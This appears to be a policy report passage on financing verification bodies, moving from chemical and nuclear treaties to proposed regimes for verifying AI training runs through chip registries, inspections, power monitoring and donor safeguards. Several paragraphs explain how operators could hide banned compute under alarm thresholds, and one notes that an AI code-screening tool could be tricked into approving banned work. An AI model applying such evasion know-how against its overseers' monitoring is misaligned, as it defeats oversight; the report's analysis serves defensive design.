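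A fund that spends its capital over a fixed period costs less. Paying $100,000 a year for 20 years takes about $1.5 million at the same return. The IAEA's bank of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, a reserve of reactor fuel for countries that lose their normal supply, works similarly. Donors provided about $150 million in advance to buy the fuel and run the bank for roughly 20 years. The bank could now stay open even if any one donor turned against it. But the money can't easily go to anything else, even if countries never need the fuel.

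### Fees on regulated firms

American law requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to recover most of its budget from the companies it regulates. Foreign donors have no say over this kind of income, and a regulator can keep collecting it as long as the industry exists. A country's parliament usually sets such fees, and the government must also keep its treasury from spending them on something else.

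Fees work best in countries that need the least help. If a National Authority costs $100,000 a year and the country has 500 chemical plants, each plant pays $200. If the country has only three plants, each pays more than $33,000, and if one closes, the other two pay $50,000 each. A country with no plants can charge only importers.

Revenue from a badly designed fee can also disappear as the treaty succeeds. Under the Montreal Protocol, developing countries had to cut their use of hydrochlorofluorocarbons, an older group of refrigerants, by 67.5% by 2025 and must cut it by 97.5% by 2030. A fee on each kilogram that once covered the whole cost of an ozone unit would now cover less than a third of it, and only 2.5% from 2030. The office would still have to look for smuggled refrigerants, and smuggling might increase. A fixed annual licence fee would be safer, though firms that pay for their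 own inspections may expect leniency.

At the international level, the nearest equivalent is a charge on inspected states. Members with chemical weapons or former production plants to destroy reimburse the OPCW for part of the cost of verifying the destruction. For 2026, the OPCW expected only EUR 248,000 from this source, 0.3% of its budget, and was urging some states to pay what they already owed.

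### Private donors

Foundations and companies can provide money that no government would. World Nuclear News' *IAEA could benefit from non-state funding, says report* describes proposals from an international working group assembled by the Partnership for a Secure America, a bipartisan group in Washington. The working group wanted the IAEA to seek more private money for nuclear security and technical cooperation, and suggested a team of corporate executives to raise it. The IAEA already had loose rules for accepting such gifts but little experience of fundraising. The working group thought the obstacles were partly cultural. The Carnegie Corporation, itself a foundation, paid for the project.

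A private donor can also persuade governments to pay. The IAEA's fuel bank began in 2006 with an offer of $50 million from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a private organisation financially backed by the investor Warren Buffett, on condition that governments provided another $100 million, which they eventually did. Very few private donors can make an offer of this size, and the Initiative chose the project before the IAEA's members had agreed to it.

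Private money suits a new building, a pilot course or a study much better than a customs officer's wages. A foundation can change its priorities when its president changes, and it has no obligation to the countries it has stopped supporting. Company money has a more obvious problem, a conflict of interest, if the company makes the equipment or will have to obey the rules.

### What voluntary money does better

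Voluntary funding remains attractive partly because it is fast. In September 2016, a month before governments adopted the Kigali Amendment, donor governments and philanthropists promised about $80 million to help countries start early. The Multilateral Fund's committee had not yet begun discussing its guidelines.

Some governments will also give more to a cause they care about than they would agree to pay if every member had to contribute. Raising a regular budget by EUR 1 million requires agreement from members who don't want the work as well as those who do. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a decision needs two thirds of the votes if consensus fails, so just over a third of the members voting can block it. A donor can give the same EUR 1 million without the other members having to pay.

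The OPCW's work in Syria shows how members can combine the two kinds of funding. Under the budget decision, voluntary contributions should remain the main source of funds for this work "insofar as sustainable". The decision also creates a Special Fund for the Syria Mission with EUR 438,498 left over from 2023, about 0.5% of the 2026 budget. Members must approve any further money for the fund, which can carry its balance over from year to year and stays open until they close it. They specified that the fund sets no precedent.

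In a statement the OPCW published, one member's delegation welcomed the fund's first appearance in the budget as evidence of "our collective commitment". The sum is tiny compared with the millions individual donors have given, and it came from late contributions rather than a new charge on members. But it gives the mission some money that doesn't depend on any one donor, and a budget line that members could increase later.

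Donors can use voluntary money to start work that members aren't ready to fund together, as they did in Syria. The work will need another source of funding to last, and its supporters have the most leverage to secure one while the donor is still paying. A donor could make its last two years of funding conditional on a budget line from the members or the recipient. If neither will provide one, the donor can at least use those two years to preserve records and transfer trained staff, rather than buy equipment that nobody has agreed to maintain.

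## What it would take to maintain AI verification capacity

In early December 2026, no treaty gave international inspectors the right to check how a country develops or uses AI. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI relies on governments to report on themselves. Anyone planning assistance for AI verification therefore has to estimate the work from proposals.

The United States and China have so far agreed on very little that anyone could inspect. In September they agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, but it was still not working in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). That month the two presidents agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*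 mentions no way of checking this. President Trump told an Asia-Pacific summit that his country opposed any global regulation that could restrain the technology, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. Asked in September about sharing American AI with China, he said, "I'm not looking to open it up" (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

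Six American companies have promised to hire an external auditor by the end of December, according to a White House statement quoted by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). The pledge is domestic and gives other governments no access.

A treaty might still come. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* considers a hypothetical agreement between Washington and Beijing to declare large AI training runs, and notes that a real one would also need cooperation from other states that host the chips. Some of those states would probably need help.

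### What the work would involve

Training an advanced AI model takes thousands of specialised chips running for months, usually in large data centres, so inspectors would have something physical to count. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a simple method that could start immediately if governments allowed access. Each government declares the data centres that hold AI chips and keeps a registry of who owns the chips and where they are. International inspectors visit, check a random sample of chips against the registry, and install cameras to make sure nobody moves the rest.

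Counting chips doesn't show what they are used for, so operators would also have to keep records of their computing work. Inspectors could re-run a sample of the recorded jobs in a data centre that both sides trust and check whether the results match. With temporary access to the code, they could also measure how much power the chips draw during a permitted job, then later monitor only the power draw for anything unusual.

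The records then have to account for the chip-hours each site had available. Suppose a site has 10,000 chips, which provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and its verified records cover 7 million. A banned training run using 5,000 chips for two months would also need 7.2 million chip-hours, so the missing 200,000 are less than 3% of that. But if 36 sites each had the same gap, the missing hours would be enough for the run. An official who sees only one country's records could miss this, so there is good reason for an international body to compare them.

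*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six sets of checks that could back one another up. One uses security features built into the chips, and two use external devices that tap the network between chips or measure things such as power. The other three rely on whistleblowers, national intelligence agencies and interviews with staff. These three could start with relatively little preparation, though nobody knows how well they would work against a government determined to cheat.

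Baker and colleagues suggest that a host government could reasonably be expected to notice a violation on its territory before an international inspector does. They don't say which organisations should do what, but the table gives one plausible division of the work.

| Task | Host state | International body | Mainly one-off costs | Recurrent costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declaring sites and chips | Makes operators report and keeps the registry | Compares the registry with chip makers' records | Legislation, software | Registry staff, updates when chips move |
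| Inspecting sites | Grants access and escorts inspectors | Counts a sample of chips, installs cameras | Cameras, seals | Wages, travel, repairs, reviewing footage |
| Measuring power and network traffic | Stops operators from interfering with the sensors | Sets the baselines and analyses the data | Sensors | Calibration, new baselines |
| Checking records of computing work | Makes operators keep complete records | Re-runs a sample of jobs | A trusted data centre | Engineers, electricity, new chips |
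| Following up suspicions | Investigates and reports | Asks questions, visits at short notice | Procedures | Investigators, protection for whistleblowers |

Under this division of labour, the international body does most of the specialised work. The host state's tasks are closer to those of a National Authority, and they fail in similar ways. For example, if nobody updates the registry, inspectors will arrive with an outdated list.

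Many governments would have to build this office almost from nothing. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found only nine dedicated AI regulators among the bodies it covered, and none of them had a stated duty to monitor violations of prohibitions. Usually an existing regulator had taken on AI as an extra job. Lee and Hedlin report in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that even in the United States, no federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents to the government.

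### What would need replacing, and how often

Good cost estimates are scarce. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), for example, selected checks that could start within about a year, but assessed their costs qualitatively instead of modelling them. Still, it is possible to identify which costs would recur.

**Staff.** Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, has an annual budget of almost $90 million, and its American counterpart has $15 million, according to Lee and Hedlin. The British figure is roughly ten times what the OPCW's assistance programme spent in 2024. In 2025 the British institute advertised technical posts at about £65,000 to £145,000 a year, which is high for the civil service but well below what leading AI companies pay. Four specialists at £100,000 each would cost £400,000 a year, several times the Multilateral Fund's minimum grant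 of $60,000 for a national ozone office. Wages would be lower in many countries, but good engineers there can move abroad or work remotely for foreign companies.

Neither institute seems to publish a turnover rate. Kommersant's *Сотрудники ИИ-компаний жалуются на стресс из-за психологического давления*, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that several employees of the British institute went on sick leave because of stress, and that many AI researchers were resigning. This shows that such work can wear people out, but not whether 5% or 35% of staff leave each year. Registry clerks would also have a much less stressful job than people rushing to test a model before its release.

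In 2025, the largest cloud companies generally assumed in their accounts that servers would last five or six years, though operators may replace AI chips sooner to get faster ones. If a site with 10,000 chips replaces them evenly over five years, 2,000 leave and 2,000 arrive each year. The registry office must then record 4,000 changes a year, or about 77 a week, not counting repairs and resales.

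New chips would also make some equipment obsolete. Inspectors would need new power baselines, because different chips draw different amounts of power for the same job. A trusted data centre would probably need some of the new chips too, since a job may give different results on older ones. If a donor paid for such a centre only once, it could be unable to check the newest sites a few years later.

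There is little direct evidence on how long a method of testing AI models stays useful, but the models change quickly. The AI Security Institute found that two recent models that anyone can download performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. A regulator that concluded only a few companies' systems could do a certain kind of hacking would need to check again within months.

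The amount of computing power worth monitoring also changes. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed to reach a given level of ability by about two thirds each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 1,000 of the same chips in two years. If the treaty aims to control that level of ability, inspectors have to lower their threshold and visit sites they could previously ignore.

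### Retention when skills also go out of date

The earlier retention calculation included only losses from staff leaving. In AI verification, some of the staff who stay will also have outdated skills, because operators will have stopped using the chips they know how to inspect. If each year a share *a* of staff leave and a share *o* of the remaining skills become obsolete, the usable share of the original capacity after *t* years is [(1 − *a*)(1 − *o*)]^*t*.

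As an illustration, suppose that 25% of a team leaves each year, that the remaining staff lose 20% of their capacity to obsolescence, and that there is no hiring or retraining. Each year leaves 0.75 × 0.8 = 60% of the previous year's capacity, so about 22% is usable after three years. A team of 20 would have eight or nine people left, doing the work of about four fully trained ones. Counting only departures would put the loss of capacity at 58% instead of 78%.

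| Usable capacity after three years | No obsolescence | 10% a year | 20% a year | 40% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of staff leave each year | 73% | 53% | 37% | 16% |
| 25% of staff leave each year | 42% | 31% | 22% | 9% |
| 40% of staff leave each year | 22% | 16% | 11% | 5% |

At 25% turnover, adding 20% obsolescence reduces capacity as much as raising turnover to 40%, but the remedies differ. Higher pay may keep people in their jobs without teaching them anything new, while a refresher course updates the knowledge of those who stay.

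Suppose a country wants the equivalent of 40 fully trained people. If yearly refresher courses keep everyone up to date, it can employ 40 people and train ten recruits a year, with about 30 of the staff needing a refresher each year. Without refreshers, it has to employ 64 people and train 16 recruits a year to do the same amount of work. The 30 short courses almost certainly cost less than the 24 extra salaries.

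A verification method may also become obsolete all at once. If it has a 20% chance each year of becoming useless, perhaps because a new chip design defeats it, it has a 51% chance of surviving three years. The average usable capacity after three years is still 22%, but the country would have either 42% left or none. Training people in two unrelated methods would give some protection against losing all of it.

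The rate of skill loss will vary by job. Checking serial numbers, reviewing camera footage and interviewing engineers should change slowly, so an official who does these jobs might lose only a few per cent of their skill each year. Someone who tests models for dangerous abilities could lose far more. New recruits may arrive with more current knowledge than the people they replace, which would make turnover less harmful than the formula suggests.

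Scher and Thiergart thought that most of the methods they reviewed needed years of research before they could be used. If a donor trains specialists now for a device that arrives in three years, the country could have about a fifth of that capacity left when the device arrives, at the illustrative rates. Registry work and basic inspection are safer to teach early.

### Could verification need very few local staff?

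One reason for a small local office is that there may be few sites to inspect. If the treaty covered only the world's 50 largest data centres, which Scher and Thiergart treat as a favourable scenario, most countries would have nothing to inspect. Twenty inspectors working 40 weeks a year could cover all 50 sites if two of them visited each site every three months and each visit took the pair two weeks, including travel and paperwork.

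Scher and Thiergart think monitoring will more likely have to cover much more computing power than this, especially over time. A government could split a training run that needs 100,000 chips among 20 data centres with 5,000 chips each, and might accept a much higher cost to hide it. If each of the 50 large sites became 20 smaller ones, the same schedule of visits would take 400 inspectors.

A treaty could require owners to keep their chips in a few monitored places. This would reduce the need for local staff more reliably than any device. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which compares proposals for enforcing AI agreements, bases its own control regime on this idea. But a country whose companies had to move their chips abroad would then depend on a foreign data centre for its computing, and its own office might shrink to one or two people. If an office has two people and 25% annual turnover,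 there is a one in three chance that both will have left after three years.

Remote monitoring could replace some visits. A chip can help prove its location by answering a timed signal from a server. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is less than 1,500 kilometres from the server. The chip signs its answer with a secret digital key, and anyone who extracted that key could make another device answer in the chip's place. In late 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought that chips secure enough to prevent this were at least two years away. A separate secure processor in a tamper-proof box beside each chip might be ready sooner, and owners could add it to existing chips.

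Built-in monitoring would reduce local inspection work but increase dependence on foreign suppliers. When a chip accepts only approved system software, the manufacturer normally decides what to approve, according to Baker and colleagues. They suggest that the verifier may be able to take over this authority. Even then, the host state would still need security updates and spare parts. Most countries buy their AI chips from a handful of foreign companies. If a supplier's government banned further service, local officials could do little, as happened in Belarus when American technicians were no longer allowed to repair 38 radiation monitors there.

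Some devices would create less of this dependence. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the link between a data centre's clusters and the outside world, so that inspectors would not need a device on every chip. As the title suggests, the method also aims to work without a processor that both sides trust. Having fewer devices would reduce maintenance, but inspectors would still need another way to find undeclared data centres.

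Seven of the eight proposals compared in *How to Catch a GPU* include on-site inspectors, and four include monitoring built into chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes physical inspection as usable now, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. Remote devices would therefore be most useful between visits.

AI tools could also take over much of the reading. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests having an AI system screen all the code at high-risk organisations and tell inspectors only about possible violations, which would also protect trade secrets. Inspectors would have to confirm that the system had reviewed all the code and that nobody could trick it into approving banned work. The paper also proposes placing full-time human auditors in some of these organisations, much as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission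 keeps resident inspectors at nuclear plants.

*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) reports interviews with people who audit AI systems with the help of AI agents. These practitioners treated the agents as systems that somebody must maintain and evaluate. A small office using such agents might need fewer people to read code but at least one who can tell when an agent is wrong, and that person would be harder to hire than a code reader.

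An office that rents its AI tool from a foreign company can lose it as suddenly as it can lose a grant. If the office downloaded a model and ran it on its own computers, no supplier could switch it off. The British institute's results suggest that downloadable models are less than a year behind the best closed ones, at least on cybersecurity. Running one locally takes chips and an engineer, so the office would give up some of its staff savings for this independence.

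Fees could pay for staff without a foreign donor, though they wouldn't reduce the number needed. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes charging AI companies for verification while barring them from choosing their evaluator. Large data centres could afford these fees far more easily than a small country's chemical plants. If a national office cost $2 million a year and the country had one data centre with 50,000 chips, the fee would be $40 per chip a year, while an advanced chip can cost tens of thousands of dollars. If the country had only 500 chips, the fee would be $4,000 per chip, and their owners might well move them somewhere cheaper.

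## Who would pay for AI verification capacity and what they could influence

A fee on AI chips can pay for a national office only after parliament has passed the law and data centres have started paying, so someone else would have to fund the training and equipment of the first inspectors. In late 2026, governments and the UN were already trying to raise money for AI capacity in developing countries, but mostly to help those countries use AI, with little attention to inspecting it.

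### Money for AI capacity in late 2026

The UN's main plan for funding AI capacity-building is a proposed voluntary fund, which Secretary-General António Guterres set out in *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (United Nations, 2025). Governments and foundations would provide the core of an initial $1 billion to $3 billion, mainly for countries with almost no AI capacity. In February 2026 he gave a target of $3 billion (UN News, 2026). The fund was still only a proposal on 23 November, almost 17 months after his report (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026), and Guterres leaves office at the end of December.

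His report also suggests ways to raise money outside aid budgets. Large technology platforms could donate between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of certain transactions. Raising $1 billion a year would require $10 trillion of these transactions at the lowest rate or $2 trillion at the highest, and any platform could stop giving. Another idea is to copy vaccine bonds, for which donor governments make legally binding pledges lasting 10 to 20 years and investors provide the money up front. The long pledges would suit an inspectorate very well, but the bonds would suit it less because they let a fund spend early, whereas an inspectorate must pay salaries every year.

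Some smaller efforts have started. A UN-supported network for AI capacity-building has 27 centres in five regions (WAM, *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards*, 2026). By July, more than 20 countries, including China, had agreed to contribute to it (Global Issues, *Global AI Governance Cannot Wait As the Digital Divide Widens*, 2026). The African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme are beginning a separate initiative in five countries (Whitehead, *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation*, 2026).

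The two leading AI powers also have their own programmes. China promised in 2024 to hold ten AI training courses for developing countries by the end of 2025. In July 2026 it launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 signatory countries, according to *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026), an article on a little-known AI news site. In July 2025 President Trump ordered a programme to promote exports of complete packages of American chips, models and software. The programme is commercial, but a country that buys a package will probably train its engineers on it too. The United States has left several UN agencies (Slodkowski, 2026, *UN chief urges AI curbs in farewell assembly speech*), so a UN fund would be unwise to rely on American money.

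Foundations tend to give for short periods. According to an Emirates Foundation white paper, most grants last one to three years, although the institutions they support can take a decade to build (Khaleej Times, *61% of the world’s venture capital now goes to AI*, 2026). The paper recommends that philanthropists fund independent evaluation of AI, among other things. Representatives of Microsoft and G42, an Emirati AI company, attended the paper's launch (Gulf News, *AI investment boom leaves social impact behind*). Both companies have large data centres, so an inspectorate that took their money might later have to inspect them.

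### Learning to use AI and learning to inspect it

The UN financing report lists computing power, data, models, skills, national strategies and international cooperation as the main needs. It doesn't list verification, understandably, since there was no agreement to verify. The closest item is a German course that teaches officials how to assess the impact of algorithms and buy AI systems. The report says more than 87% of graduates have "implemented national AI strategies" within 18 months, but governments implement national strategies, so it's unclear what each graduate did. None of the skills listed would help anyone find an undeclared training run.

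Some aid would create more work for inspectors. Participants at the Barbados summit proposed regional pools of AI chips that several countries could share, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). A large enough pool would be another site to declare and inspect.

Other skills do overlap. A UN scientific panel has found that safety protections are easier to bypass in some less widely used languages, and that test questions written with native speakers help countries check how a system performs locally (summarized in the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*). A team that does such testing could also examine a company's claims about its model. It would still have to confirm that the company had submitted the same model it was using. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the submitted model and the one in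 use inside protected hardware and comparing them, but they doubt that existing chips could keep out a determined government.

The proposed fund is also a poor match for permanent duties, because it would have an exit strategy and would try to move each country up one level in two to four years. Yet the report says that AI skills need constant updating and "ongoing investment". Divided equally among the 92 countries that the UN classes as vulnerable, $1 billion would come to about $11 million each, or $2.7 million a year for four years, after which the money would end. A verification office costing $2 million a year would use nearly three quarters of that annual amount, or about a quarter if the fund were $3 billion.

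UN Secretary-General Guterres's call for a shared framework for managing AI risks could lead to some funding for work related to verification. He wants the framework to include independent evaluation of advanced models and support for every country to carry out such evaluations. But the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, says it would be neither a treaty nor a regulation (Head Topics, *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*). It might pay for national testing teams long before anyone has the right to send inspectors abroad.

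### Donors who would face inspection themselves

Guterres has said that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15%, according to Black Engineer's *Global AI Governance Takes Center Stage*. Their governments are also among those best able to train inspectors.

This conflict of interest exists in chemical weapons assistance too, since the OPCW inspects plants in the countries that fund its courses. But no donor has close to three quarters of the world's chemical plants. AI inspectors would also need the same kinds of chips they were checking, and often the same companies' cloud services and software, whereas a chemical laboratory doesn't have to buy its mass spectrometer from a company it inspects.

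Compulsory contributions would remove donors' discretion, but funding would still be concentrated. If members shared a $100 million budget in proportion to those computing figures, the United States would pay $75 million, China $15 million and everyone else $10 million. One missed American payment would remove three quarters of the income, compared with about a fifth at the OPCW. Capping each member's share at 22%, as the Multilateral Fund does, would limit that risk, but the countries other than the United States and China would then have to pay $63 million, despite having only a tenth of the computing power.

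Gifts from companies are even more awkward. The UN report suggests that companies could provide computing power or training cheaply and, in return, gain access to new markets and a chance to recruit local talent. This may be a fair trade for a hospital that needs computing power, but an inspectorate could end up relying on an operator for the computing power or training it needs to check that operator.

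As partial protection against this, the report proposes publishing contributions and decisions, having independent panels assess projects, and keeping commercial interests from dominating the advisory group. But donors would sit on the committee that guides the fund, and the report doesn't promise recipients the equal say they have in the Multilateral Fund.

### Where a donor could have influence

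| Decision | What a donor could gain | How this might show | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which states get equipment first | Early checks on rivals' sites, later checks on its own companies' | Large sites wait while smaller ones get help | Members approve a ranking by computing power |
| What inspectors learn to look for | Inspectors who miss its companies' likely violations | Trainees find some planted violations but not others | A common syllabus and surprise tests |
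| Whose tools inspectors use | Future sales, and methods that suit its own chips | Another tool gives a different result from the same data | Open designs and a second tool |
| Who sees the data | Trade secrets, or early warning of an investigation | An operator reacts before the official report | Equal access for the host and the international body, with a log |
| Who can withdraw updates | Leverage in an unrelated dispute | Delays follow political quarrels | Local copies and guaranteed support |
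| Who employs the experts | Staff who depend on it for their next job | Findings soften before contracts end | International contracts and limits on later jobs |

The order in which states get equipment is the easiest of these to check, because anyone can compare a list of recipients with a list of data centres. A biased course is much harder to spot, since every statement in it may be true. Suppose a donor's companies spread their work over many medium-sized data centres. A course that spent four days on counting chips at one huge site and an hour on training runs split between sites would produce competent inspectors who would probably miss those companies' violations. The bias may be unintentional, since instructors naturally teach what they know best.

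Donors could influence verification tools years before any inspector used them. Baker and colleagues list research funding as an open problem and suggest AI security institutes, philanthropists and DARPA, the US military's research agency, as possible sources. If DARPA paid for the only well-tested network monitor, China might reject it even if it worked perfectly, so Baker and colleagues want all sides to vet such devices. Publishing the design would help, but someone would still have to scan the finished chips to check that the factory had followed it, and the scanning methods need more research.

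Data can be valuable even when it contains no code. For example, a competitor may be able to tell from a sudden rise in power use when a company has started training a large model. A sealed device could protect the company by analysing the readings and releasing only "consistent" or "inconsistent", but inspectors would then depend on whoever built the device.

A supplier can withhold an update or send one that changes what a tool detects. If the supplier withholds an update, inspectors can keep using the old version, but only until operators install new chips. To catch unwanted changes, someone outside the company needs to test each update before inspectors install it. Some devices could also shut chips down as well as monitor them, and Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action that uses these devices.

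At the Barbados summit, Prime Minister Mia Mottley said that buyers of AI should be able to cut off a model in an emergency, and that this "has to be a condition of the sale". A verification office needs nearly the opposite condition, a right to keep using its tools even if the seller wants to withdraw them. Small states have some bargaining power if they negotiate together. President Macron of France told the same summit that companies should have to accept a set of AI security principles before they can enter markets. Countries could likewise require companies to supply inspectors with spare parts and updates as a condition of building a data centre.

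Who employs the experts matters for the same reason that UNSCOM's borrowed inspectors were a liability. In AI, their next employer may matter as much. An inspector on a civil servant's salary might hope to join the company that runs the data centre being inspected, where the pay could be several times higher. A two-year ban on such moves would reduce the temptation, but it would also put off some of the best applicants.

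### One data centre and its home government

In a hypothetical case, a foreign company runs a data centre with 50,000 AI chips in a small country. A treaty requires the country to check that the company declares all its large training runs. The company's home government offers to train six local inspectors and to give them power meters, software and three years of technical support. Nobody else makes an offer, so the country accepts.

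The software compares the company's records with the time its chips had available, which is 36 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. It raises an alarm if more than 5% of that time is unexplained, so the company can leave up to 1.8 million chip-hours unexplained each month. The banned run in the earlier example needed 7.2 million, so the company could complete it in four months without setting off an alarm. With a 1% limit, it would need 20 months.

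The 5% limit may have a good reason behind it. Chips break, jobs crash and records have gaps. If an honest operator normally fails to explain 3% of its computing time, a 1% limit would produce an alarm every month, and inspectors would soon stop taking alarms seriously. Someone looking only at this country couldn't tell whether the donor chose the limit to protect its company or to make the software usable.

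Comparing limits across countries would reveal more. If the same donor used a 5% limit where its own companies operated and a 1% limit where their rivals did, it would need to explain the difference. The international body is best placed to make this comparison, and it could set the limits itself. It should also vary them unpredictably, because the donor will know any fixed limit and could tell the operator.

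Suppose an alarm goes off. The inspectors can't interpret the detailed logs, so they call the donor's help desk, which asks for a week to rule out a faulty sensor. That may be sensible advice, but it means that the operator's home government, as the donor, learns of the suspicion before any other treaty member and has a week to warn the company. The simplest protection is for the system to send the raw readings to the international body as soon as the alarm goes off, so that the help desk can still give advice without delaying the news.

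In the third year the company replaces its chips, and the inspectors need new measurements of how much power a normal job uses. By then the host and the home government are arguing about how much tax the data centre should pay. The home government continues its support but keeps postponing the visit of the engineers who would take the measurements. Without those measurements, the inspectors can still count chips but can no longer tell from the power readings what the chips are doing.

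A treaty could prevent this by forbidding operators to use new chips until the inspectors had working measurements for them. The delay would cost the operator money, so it would have a strong reason to press its own government to send the engineers. The host would also lose tax revenue while the chips stood idle, so it would need the international body's support to enforce the rule.

Even without a donor, the host country has reasons not to find violations. It wants the jobs and tax revenue, and the company might leave if it were found to have broken the rules. Replacing the home government's instructors with neutral ones would improve the inspectors' skills but do little to make their ministry want to find violations. The international body would have to make its own visits to a site this important to the country.

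### Evaluators inside AI companies

AI companies have begun to invite outside checks before any treaty requires them. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the company would let third-party evaluators work inside it, and OpenAI promised to do the same. How far other people can trust the results will depend partly on whether the companies pay these evaluators. The case is simpler for the six American companies that have promised to hire an external auditor by the end of December, because a company normally chooses and pays the auditor it hires.

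The best evidence on such arrangements comes from pollution control in India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and a colleague, reports an experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, where plants had to have their pollution audited and chose and paid the auditor themselves. For a randomly selected group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. They also had other people repeat some of the measurements. Auditors under the old system often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was really above it. Those under the new system were about 80% less likely to report a violation as compliance, and the plants then cut their pollution.

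The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the payments. Measuring smoke is also much simpler than judging an AI model. Still, AI companies could easily copy the experiment's main features. Each could pay into a pool, and an independent body could assign the evaluators and have a second team repeat part of their work.

An evaluator can decline fees and still depend on the company it evaluates. METR, a Californian non-profit that tests advanced models, has in the past accepted free access and computing credits from developers but no payment for its evaluations. Refusing payment removes one incentive to please the company. But the evaluation still ends if the company withdraws access, so a fixed term and a right to publish may protect an embedded evaluator more than changing who pays it.

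None of this would do much to reassure a rival government. Chinese officials have little reason to trust an American evaluator's findings about an American company, whoever pays the evaluator. An international agreement would need evaluators whom both sides had approved, or a way for each side to repeat the other's tests.

### Could donors keep one another in check?

A host state that accepts help from both the United States and China can compare what they teach and ask each to explain the other's omissions. It can also keep working if one of them leaves. But it has to maintain a second set of equipment, which a small office may not be able to afford.

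Mixed teams are a cheaper version of the same idea, but they help most when the members have learned from different people. Suppose each of two inspectors would miss a certain violation 40% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both miss it 16% of the time. Now suppose they use the same donor's software, which has a 20% chance of hiding the violation from both inspectors, and each otherwise misses it 25% of the time. Each inspector still misses it 40% of the time overall, but the chance that both miss it rises from 16% to 25%, even if they come from different countries.

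A more serious limit of rivalry is that the United States and China, even while competing for influence over inspectors, might both prefer gentle inspections because both have large data centres and secrets to protect. Countries with less computing power would have more reason to want strict ones. According to Head Topics, 32 states and the European Commission have signed a call by Norway and Finland for control of the most advanced models. Governments like these could pay for the syllabus and the surprise tests even if they couldn't afford the equipment.

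The strongest argument for accepting money from interested donors is that many countries have almost nothing to begin with. Guterres has pointed out that many lack the expertise to assess AI systems or protect their citizens from them, according to TechCentral.ie's *UN chief Guterres calls for global framework to manage risks*. Gill has cited World Bank figures showing that high-income countries have 500 computer incident response teams, while low-income countries have six. In remarks published by the United Nations, Guterres called public spending on AI capacity for developing countries "a rounding error" next to private investment in AI infrastructure. Even a course slanted toward a donor's interests can teach officials to read a chip registry and ask an operator difficult questions.

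Weak national inspectors could do harm if others relied on them too much. Suppose international inspectors working alone would catch 50% of violations, and a donor-trained national office would independently catch 30%. Together they would catch 65%. If the international body then cut its visits because the country had its own inspectors, and caught only 25%, the two together would catch about 48%, slightly less than the 50% caught before the donor arrived.
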